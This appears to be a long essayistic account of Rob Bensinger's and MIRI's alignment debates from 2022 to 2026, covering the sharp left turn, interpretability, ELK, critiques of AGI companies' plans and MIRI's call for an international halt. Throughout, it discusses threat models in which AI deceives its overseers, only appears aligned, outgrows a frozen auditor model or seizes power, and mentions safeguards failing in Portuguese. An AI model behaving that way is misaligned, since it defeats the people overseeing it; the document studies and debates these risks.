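Bensinger agreed that an aligned AGI would have to be ready very soon after AGI became possible, but he thought the rest of the plan looked very bad, for reasons that Soares published. He argued that making an image classifier more cautious has little in common with making an AGI safe, and compared the two tasks to building a safe bridge and a safe elevator. Moving effort from AGI to classifiers would therefore waste it. He also objected to calling the work "alignment", because people might conclude that the field was doing very well when its main problem was untouched. He accepted that somebody would have to solve value extrapolation eventually, but thought the big bottleneck was interpretability, the study of an AI's internal workings to learn what it is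 computing.

Gorman accepted that aligning AGI isn't just a larger version of making narrow AI robust. But she argued that if researchers have to lay the foundations before AGI arrives, and nobody knows when or where it will, they need a scaled-down version of the problem to start on now. She said she and Armstrong were working towards something that would meet the aims of interpretability better than existing methods. She also agreed with Soares that AI acquires capabilities more easily than an understanding of human values, and saw this as a reason to put more effort into teaching those values. She hoped some of the methods would carry over.

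Armstrong described an experiment in which an image classifier learns from labelled pictures of faces with words written on them. The expression always matches the word, so the labels don't show whether to classify by expression or by text. The classifier then receives unlabelled pictures in which the two differ, detects that either feature would fit its training labels, and requests a human label for a smiling face marked "SAD". Armstrong sees this as a small first step towards an AI that revises its goals whenever its understanding of the world becomes more detailed, so that its alignment changes as its capabilities grow. He chose such a narrow case because, after many years in the area, he had concluded that philosophy and mathematics had gone as far as they could for the time being and that progress now needed experiments. He planned to extend the method to language models and other systems.

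He also responded on interpretability, saying that the picture the classifier flags for people shows them which rival goals it is choosing between. But by his own account, the classifier doesn't deeply understand faces or text, and the human doesn't know which features it is using. The picture helps explain one decision, but it gives people much less understanding than Bensinger wanted.

Soares listed requests for labels among the shallow ideas worth implementing, and said it would be embarrassing not to try them. Such requests help specify a goal once somebody can make an AGI pursue whatever its makers specify, which Soares thinks nobody can do.

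The participants disagreed about whether lessons from classifiers carry over to AGI, and none of them had evidence either way. Bensinger's bridge and elevator examples illustrate his view but don't support it, and he presented that view as his personal model of the problem. Gorman called her answer "a hopeful statement".

### How much interpretability would be enough

Bensinger's emphasis on interpretability might suggest that he expected it to solve alignment. Soares, who wrote that he liked Bensinger's reply to Armstrong, was much more guarded. Discussing the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, Soares set three conditions for interpretability to solve the hard problems:

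- The tools must still work on fairly difficult concepts in an AGI that has taken the sharp left turn.
- The AGI's design must happen to make it especially easy to aim at a concept of someone's choosing.
- The tools must give people such a deep understanding of this alien mind that they can use it to do the aiming.

He was sceptical of all three, and the condition about design depends partly on luck. He expected interpretability to make some other plan more effective, if one was found. He strongly supported interpretability work and rated its chance of complete success slightly above that of natural abstractions, though he thought both were very unlikely to succeed completely. He partly feared that people would use interpretability tools to increase AI's capabilities long before the tools were good enough to help with the hard part.

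The two positions are compatible, because removing a bottleneck allows progress without solving the whole problem. Bensinger was telling Armstrong what researchers should work on first, while Soares was describing what success would require. Someone who read only Bensinger's reply could easily become more hopeful about interpretability than either man was.

### Bensinger's signed comments

Most of Bensinger's comments on the 2022 posts are hard to attribute with confidence because many copies of the threads leave out the commenters' names, but four comments under Soares's post carry Bensinger's name.

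Two date from 12 July, the day the post appeared, and concern its tone. Devin Kalish had objected to the word "dignity", which recalled an April Fools' Day post by Yudkowsky about dying with dignity. Kalish said the April post had caused months of poor mental health. Bensinger apologised and agreed that nobody should have framed the April post as an April Fools' joke. He thought the idea of dignity motivated some people but was confident many others shouldn't regularly think in those terms.

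In the September comments, Ben West pointed out that scientists trying to understand the human brain spend much of their time on animal brains. He asked whether Soares thought someone could understand a chimpanzee's brain perfectly and still have learned nothing useful about humans. Bensinger said this was too strong, and that Soares and Yudkowsky would have said so if they considered a perfect understanding of GPT-3 useless. He then gave his best guess at Soares's view, which he called his "Nate-model". In this model, most current work on interpreting AI systems wasn't aiming for deep mastery of how they reason, and the work that was aiming for it wasn't making meaningful progress. Much other alignment research assumed that no leap like the one from chimpanzees to humans was coming. Even if the AI equivalent of a human mind turned out to be easier to understand than the equivalent of a chimpanzee's,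 researchers would have far less time to understand it.

On this account, studying today's models is worthwhile, but hardly anyone was studying them deeply enough. This criticism is milder than a quick reading of the July post might suggest.

### Getting researchers and companies to talk

In June 2022 Bensinger discussed why so few people worked on the problem, in a Twitter thread about whether people building AGI knew the risks. One participant thought that nobody had set out the case clearly enough, and another that people resist the idea that their jobs do harm. Bensinger disagreed with the first, saying there were plenty of good introductions. He thought the resistance was only a small part of the explanation, because machine-learning researchers could talk about AGI far more than they did without coming close to resigning.

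Bensinger thought the information was spreading too slowly because researchers who became worried seldom told their colleagues. They didn't want to sound like cranks, and colleagues might take the subject as an attack on the field. Scientists also have little practice at forecasting technology or holding back research because of its long-term effects. So they put the matter off indefinitely, argued about the definition of AGI, or said that predicting the future wasn't a scientist's job. Bensinger proposed that people say bluntly what they believed until the subject stopped sounding strange.

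He offered no survey to back this up, but one reader who had worked in a large technology company's AI lab similarly said that raising AGI risk there was a faux pas, even over lunch. But the reader concluded that better arguments would achieve little until the subject gained social standing, because most engineers take their moral cues from the people around them. Bensinger's call for candour partly allows for this, since it aims to change what people feel able to say, but it would still fail if listeners dismissed the blunt speakers as outsiders.

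Rob Bensinger's two December essays applied the same idea to companies. In his challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans, he held up OpenAI as the example, even though Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with its plan to use relatively unaligned AI to help align AI. A plan could leave sensitive details vague and branch where the company expected to learn more, but it had to be more than a promise to be especially conscientious once the company had an AGI. Writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can spot contradictions and see what has to change when new information arrives.

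Some readers thought MIRI should have shown the companies a draft first. One argued that a well-regarded organisation with paid staff should meet a higher standard than an ordinary forum user, and that asking would have taken little time. A commenter writing as a MIRI staff member replied that people who feel obliged to consult an organisation before criticising it often end up saying nothing. That is a good reason not to require consultation as a general rule, but it is a weaker defence of this essay, since a single email might have corrected Yudkowsky's impression that the two companies had no plan.

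The companion essay, Rob Bensinger's *Thoughts on AGI organizations and capabilities work*, went further and asked the companies to pause capabilities work, or at least to stop publishing it. Bensinger reports Soares's view that researchers already had plenty of AI systems to study and understood them poorly. Soares thought more capable systems would mostly help with work that many people could do in parallel, whereas progress on alignment was limited by steps that had to be done in sequence. He accepted that some trial and error with real AGI would be unavoidable, but thought the short time available would only be enough to adjust a detailed plan, not to invent the field. He also thought a company could do good by stopping alone, because any delay gives everyone more time.

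In a footnote, Bensinger says that criticism of a published plan can change it, as it did when researchers argued against Elon Musk and Sam Altman's original plan for OpenAI. If a company ignored good objections, researchers could work for one with a better plan, which would give companies a reason to compete on how sensible their plans were.

The December challenge also invited readers to criticise OpenAI's plan before MIRI did, in the hope of making MIRI's critique unnecessary. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, which appeared in March 2023, was that kind of response, though the challenge may not have prompted it. It credits OpenAI's team with several good ideas and with acknowledging key difficulties, then describes problems the plan doesn't adequately address.

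## How the criticised researchers replied, and where the dispute stands

Soares had invited objections, and several of the researchers he criticised replied in the comments on his July 2022 post. Most of them agreed that their work didn't deal with the sharp left turn, but disagreed with him about whether it needed to.

### Christiano, Wentworth and the missing examples

Paul Christiano, whose research centre had proposed ELK, wrote the longest reply. He thinks researchers should try to solve the hardest difficulties that anyone can describe concretely, and give up on an approach only once it's fairly clear where it gets stuck. He wanted examples of how an AI might think that would defeat a particular plan, with enough detail to show which step would fail, though they didn't have to be mathematically formal. In his view, Soares was relying on an intuition about the "hard part" that had not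 yet been tested much against either reality or formal reasoning.

Soares had argued that an AGI might gain its new abilities by some route other than gradient descent. Christiano said he often thought about such routes, and gave four:

- The AI might run its own internal search for good hypotheses or strategies.
- Patterns of thought inside it might compete, so that the ones best at gaining influence take over.
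- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might use new algorithms that bring alignment problems of their own.

He thought some of these were real problems, but saw none as a reason to abandon his approach. Aligning an internal search seemed to him much like aligning gradient descent, except that developers can't reach the search directly and have to train the AI to align it. Competition between patterns of thought seemed harder to control, though not obviously impossible. He hoped the AI itself would help with the other two, since a system that is aligned so far will try to think in ways that keep it aligned. He used Soares's own comparison with evolution to support this, arguing that if people had cared about the amount of human DNA in the universe, they would have tried to develop a culture that increased it.

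That hope requires the AI to be aligned before it starts improving its own thinking. Soares expects that it will only look aligned by then, as OpenMind's systems did, so the two men disagree about whether the AI will be aligned before the turn as well as about the turn itself.

On ELK, Christiano aimed to update the system that reports the AI's knowledge after every small step of training. The system would then only have to follow a slight change each time, rather than interpret a fully trained alien mind. He asked Soares to describe a computation that this system couldn't follow. He thought that without such an example, Soares was saying little more than that ELK might be unsolvable.

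John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions Soares had praised, objected to Christiano's whole method. He summarised Christiano, uncharitably by his own admission, as assuming that finding a faithful concrete statement of the problem isn't the hard part. If it is, researchers could work on the parts they can already state and never reach the rest. Wentworth thought they should notice when similar obstacles keep appearing in different plans, and try to work out what the obstacles have in common. He compared ignoring the pattern until someone can state it exactly to refusing to judge an updated covid vaccine before the last stage of trials.

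Christiano replied that he would agree if there were such a pattern, but that existing plans fail for more basic reasons that people can already describe, such as an AI deceiving its overseers. He knew of no plan that avoided all of these problems and then failed for a reason best summed up as a sharp left turn. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known way of intercepting messages while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that "security is really hard".

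This seems right to me as far as it goes. The examples Christiano wanted were hypothetical, so Soares couldn't excuse their absence by saying that the turn hadn't happened yet. It was apparently Wentworth who answered "I basically buy it", although elsewhere in the thread he still thought Christiano was throwing away useful evidence.

Another commenter suggested that Christiano wanted concrete problems while Soares and Yudkowsky wanted concrete solutions. Christiano disagreed. He thought the MIRI side was vague about everything, and expected them to say that he was concrete only about the parts that didn't matter.

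### Shah and Ngo on the odds

Rohin Shah readily admitted that his plans did little about the sharp left turn. He thought it unlikely and was trying to solve alignment in the scenarios he expected. He added that his reason for not focusing on the turn was not that the situation would be hopeless if it happened.

Shah understood Soares to believe that there is roughly one natural structure for high capability, so nearly any AGI will end up with it. At some point, an AI would switch from muddled-together abilities and aims to clean abilities and muddled aims. Shah agreed that if this is correct, his own methods wouldn't help much unless they succeeded wildly. But he thought that if several structures are possible and the dangerous one is merely the default, better oversight might steer an AI towards a different one. He planned to strengthen oversight as much as possible, so that it would catch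 problems in the AI's reasoning as well as its actions.

Richard Ngo objected to Soares's confidence. Soares had written an imaginary version of Ngo who couldn't see why anyone was worried. Ngo replied that he was worried, for the same reasons, and gave Soares's view a credence of perhaps 20%. He had recently written a similar post, listing research directions and why he didn't expect them to solve the problem if it turned out to be hard, but he also found many other possibilities plausible. Soares had said he could already see why the clever ideas he'd considered would fail, and Ngo pointed out that unexpected ideas are by definition ones nobody has considered yet.

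Ngo's figure still supports a good part of Soares's case. Soares's main complaint was that the field put almost no effort into the turn, and if there is a one-in-five chance that he is right, the turn deserves a serious share of that effort.

### Disputed descriptions

Others replied that Soares had misdescribed the work. The researcher who wrote most of the alignment appendix to the Truthful AI paper said that nobody had proposed truthfulness as a way around the central difficulties. According to the appendix, work on truthfulness is likely to meet many of the same obstacles as other alignment research. The paper was also partly about governance, where truthful AI might be a useful aim whatever happens with alignment.

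A researcher on the ELK project said the team explicitly did not rely on asking an AI whether it was being deceptive, because the AI might not know. The team hoped to get answers only to the narrow set of questions needed to judge how good an action's consequences would be. ELK was meant to help give an AI the right objective in training. The researcher said the sharp left turn seemed to concern a different problem, which is whether the AI comes to pursue that objective.

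These corrections mostly support Soares's verdict that the projects don't address the sharp left turn. But they count against his suggestion that the researchers had assumed the problem away, because one can leave a problem to others without assuming it doesn't exist.

Wentworth objected that he had never spent much time on a theory of human values, which had only come up once in a conversation with Yudkowsky. He was studying how minds represent abstractions, and noted with amusement that this work looked like a much more ambitious version of interpretability. Armstrong apologised for again failing to explain that requests for labels were a minor part of his methods. Another commenter thought MIRI's circle had misrepresented Drexler's ideas for years, and that this had harmed the field.

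The reader who disliked Soares's imaginary paraphrases preferred quotations because they let the audience check that a critic isn't arguing with a stereotype. Soares had hoped that the comments would correct his mistakes, and they largely did. LessWrong's editors featured the post, arguing that people could waste years on poor research if everyone politely left everyone else alone.

### What recent AI can and can't settle

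The evidence has shifted most on whether the sharp left turn is likely. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Bensinger recalls that Christiano, one of the critics, put the chance of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's power, at 30% in 2018. In 2022 Christiano said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics, which he did. But the bet was only about capabilities, and the sharp left turn also requires alignment to fail.

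Bensinger no longer relies much on the claim that AI progress will be abrupt. He wrote the 2025 essay to defend *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, against the philosopher William MacAskill. In the book's disaster story, AI stalls at around human level, partly to show that disaster doesn't require a sudden leap. Bensinger compares gradual progress to driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. He also expected AI to keep advancing in large, visible steps, and suggested solving the Riemann hypothesis as a good guess for a future one.

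It is harder to tell how well trained behaviour holds up. The models of 2025 and 2026 behave as their developers intend across a wide range of requests, but they also keep doing things nobody intended. Bensinger's examples include safeguards that fail when a user switches to Portuguese, and chatbots that have steered a small minority of users into psychotic breaks. MacAskill describes such models as imperfectly aligned, not catastrophically misaligned. Bensinger replies that imperfection matters less than whether AIs' aims hold up in cases no one anticipated or trained for. AIs face such cases as they become more capable and find new options.

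He therefore gives little weight to a model serving users well or passing an ethics exam. He compares relying on such evidence to feeling safe from a coup because your general receives only one new soldier a day. Tests of a general who can't yet seize power are weak evidence of how he will act once he can, however slowly his army grew.

The analogy explains why good behaviour might mislead. But Bensinger counts today's bad behaviour as evidence that training produces a mess of conflicting drives. If failures are evidence of such a mess, continued good behaviour on increasingly hard tasks should be at least some evidence against it. He also fairly asks the optimists what result would convince them that their approach isn't working, and how much time governments would have left to respond.

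People replying to Soares also discussed whether an AI will gain much of its ability outside training. One commenter gave Christiano the kind of concrete story he had asked for. A language model whose internal settings no longer change could still write notes, test ideas, record the results and design better prompts for itself. The whole system might become much more capable without further training, while the model that was supposed to audit it, also frozen, did not keep up. Another commenter, who doubted that AGI would work this way, thought Soares and Yudkowsky pictured an AI that runs and learns for a very long time between one training step and the next. In that case Christiano's reporter would face a large change after all.

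Developers now routinely run models as agents that keep notes and work for long stretches, so the models' abilities grow somewhat outside training. Soares's argument requires that this growth be large and that alignment not keep up with it. He had already said he couldn't specify a threshold in advance.

No experiment is likely to settle whether a problem must be concrete before it can guide research, though one good example of the kind Christiano asked for would help. In his 2025 essay, Bensinger restates MIRI's case without relying on evolution. He argues that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal forces that happen to balance in training, and that developers' fixes hide the symptoms because developers have little insight into the causes. This is more explicit than the 2022 version, but he still doesn't specify which computation would escape which safeguard. In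 a passage that mixes his views with a colleague's, the essay compares the road to superintelligence to a minefield that people want to sprint across. It asks those people for specifics, as Christiano asked MIRI, because their plans would be easier to criticise if they said which path they meant to take.

### MIRI's turn to policy

In 2022, Soares had treated political agreement as another way of avoiding the technical problem. He had an imaginary version of the researcher Andrew Critch propose that the AGI companies agree not to race, and answered that "that ship sailed in, like, late 2015". He wrote that global regulation "can't be done", though he would have liked someone to prove him wrong and suggested practising on pandemic preparedness. He also doubted that officials could tell real solutions from bad ones, and expected unaligned AGI to get cheaper to build every year. But he granted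 that good enough global coordination would be a way to win.

By 2025 MIRI's public advocacy was mostly for that option. The book calls for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, enforced by monitoring advanced AI chips. It suggests that monitoring might apply to collections of more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Bensinger corrected a reader who took this for a ban on owning more than eight. Inspectors would check that nobody was using the larger collections to bring superintelligence closer. A later commenter on Soares's 2022 post argued that recent political progress was evidence for Critch's strategy and against Soares, even if the strategy would still probably fail.

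Bensinger had set out the case for a ban in reply to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) thought its forecasts of imminent AGI needed more scrutiny. As Bensinger describes Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States government would build and align a superintelligence before its rivals could. Bensinger argued that this would take major discoveries within a few years, in a field that has advanced slowly, and very precise work by a large bureaucracy. He likened it to opening a combination lock with thirty digits. Under a ban, he argued, governments would only have to say no, which they often do to technologies far less dangerous than AGI, and the ban could work even if they overreacted somewhat.

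He added that both plans need American officials to understand the danger. He thought it would be strange for officials who understood it to race towards it when they could lead an alliance to prohibit it.

The comparison is persuasive about passing a ban but less so about keeping one in place. Bensinger warns that Aschenbrenner's plan could fail if superintelligence takes less computing power than expected. Lower computing requirements would also make a ban harder to enforce, which is close to Soares's own objection in 2022.

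Bensinger still wanted some people to work on alignment, because the future is hard to predict. But he thought that success in the near future was too unlikely to plan around, and that alignment researchers as a group had so far mainly brought AGI closer. He had moved on from MIRI's 2022 question of which research would solve the hard problem to the question of what would happen if none of it did.

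### The misreading of MacAskill

MacAskill had said the halt proposed in the book was extremely unlikely and could be harmful, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up. He also thought it distracted from more practical technical and governance work. Bensinger concluded that MacAskill was "more or less calling on governments to sit back and let it happen" and opposed monitoring computing power.

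Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, told Bensinger that he was reading far too much into one paragraph. Bensinger added a note to the top of his essay saying so, and MacAskill then rejected both claims. MacAskill put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1–10%, supported monitoring and trying many measures at once, and wanted to slow AI down once it could do most AI research by itself. Bensinger was partly right, though, because MacAskill leaned towards thinking that faster progress at that moment was mildly good.

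Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research told Bensinger that the essay had shocked him. He thought that when someone gave a reason things would probably be fine, MIRI staff often mistook it for a plan that was supposed to guarantee success, when the reason was often just a feature of the world. Similarly, he thought they mistook pointing out a hole in an argument for disaster for promising that all would go well.

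This may also apply to the 2022 post. Soares listed Hebbar's argument and the general outlook of Ngo and Shah among the proposals that assume the problem away, though both were largely reasons to doubt that the problem would arise in the form he expected.

Bensinger conceded that he had been overconfident. He hadn't known enough about MacAskill's current views, and still partly associated him with an earlier period when, as Bensinger remembered it, near-term catastrophes hardly worried him. He said he should have set out the tensions in the review and asked MacAskill which side he took, instead of basing an essay on his best guess. But he maintained that MacAskill had played down his own worries, that most readers would come away with a similar impression, and that the review misrepresented MIRI in many places. Shlegeris disagreed about the review. He had asked AI models to assess Bensinger's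 summary using only the review's text, and they also rated the summary unfair.

Bensinger was pleased to learn how much MacAskill seemed to accept, including monitoring and the value of being able to slow down. He said such points mattered overwhelmingly more to MIRI than whether the risk was 20–50% or much worse. Shlegeris replied that the book emphasised the claim that disaster was overwhelmingly likely, so critics could reasonably answer it. MacAskill asked how anyone could be confident that present research, even with extra time and help from near-human AI, would be so inadequate that only a global moratorium could make a difference. In his essay, Bensinger estimates that humans and such AIs would make "basically none" of the progress needed, because they would mislead themselves with shallow fixes. MacAskill did not find this judgement convincing.

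### Bensinger in 2026

Bensinger still works on communications at MIRI, where he says he has been for 13 years. In 2026 he criticised Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and "a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" (people around the grant-maker Open Philanthropy). He accused them of playing down the danger and of assuming, until someone proved otherwise, that alignment was manageable and international agreement was impossible.

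Shlegeris thought parts of this reasonably described Anthropic's leaders but not the Open Philanthropy researchers he knew. He advised readers to place "very little trust in claims Rob makes about what other people believe". Bensinger apologised for conflating the two groups and for putting sarcastic criticisms into his summaries of their views. He had admitted much the same fault the year before, so his accounts of his opponents need checking against what they wrote.

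Bensinger stood by his complaint about candour. He argued that Anthropic's typical public statement, weighted by how prominently the company displays it, leaves outsiders with no idea how dangerous its own staff think the situation is. The complaint doesn't depend on the sharp left turn, and Bensinger said someone could accept everything he had written and still believe Anthropic had a chance of aligning a superintelligence.

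The writer Scott Alexander accused MIRI of undermining every strategy except its own. He also doubted that governments had ever successfully banned anything as valuable and as far advanced as AI. Bensinger asked how his own criticism was supposed to stop anyone at Anthropic from doing their research. He agreed that his remarks about how readily governments ban things were too glib if taken to mean that banning AI would be easy. He had meant to counter people who dismissed the idea, and he described a ban as "hard but maybe doable".
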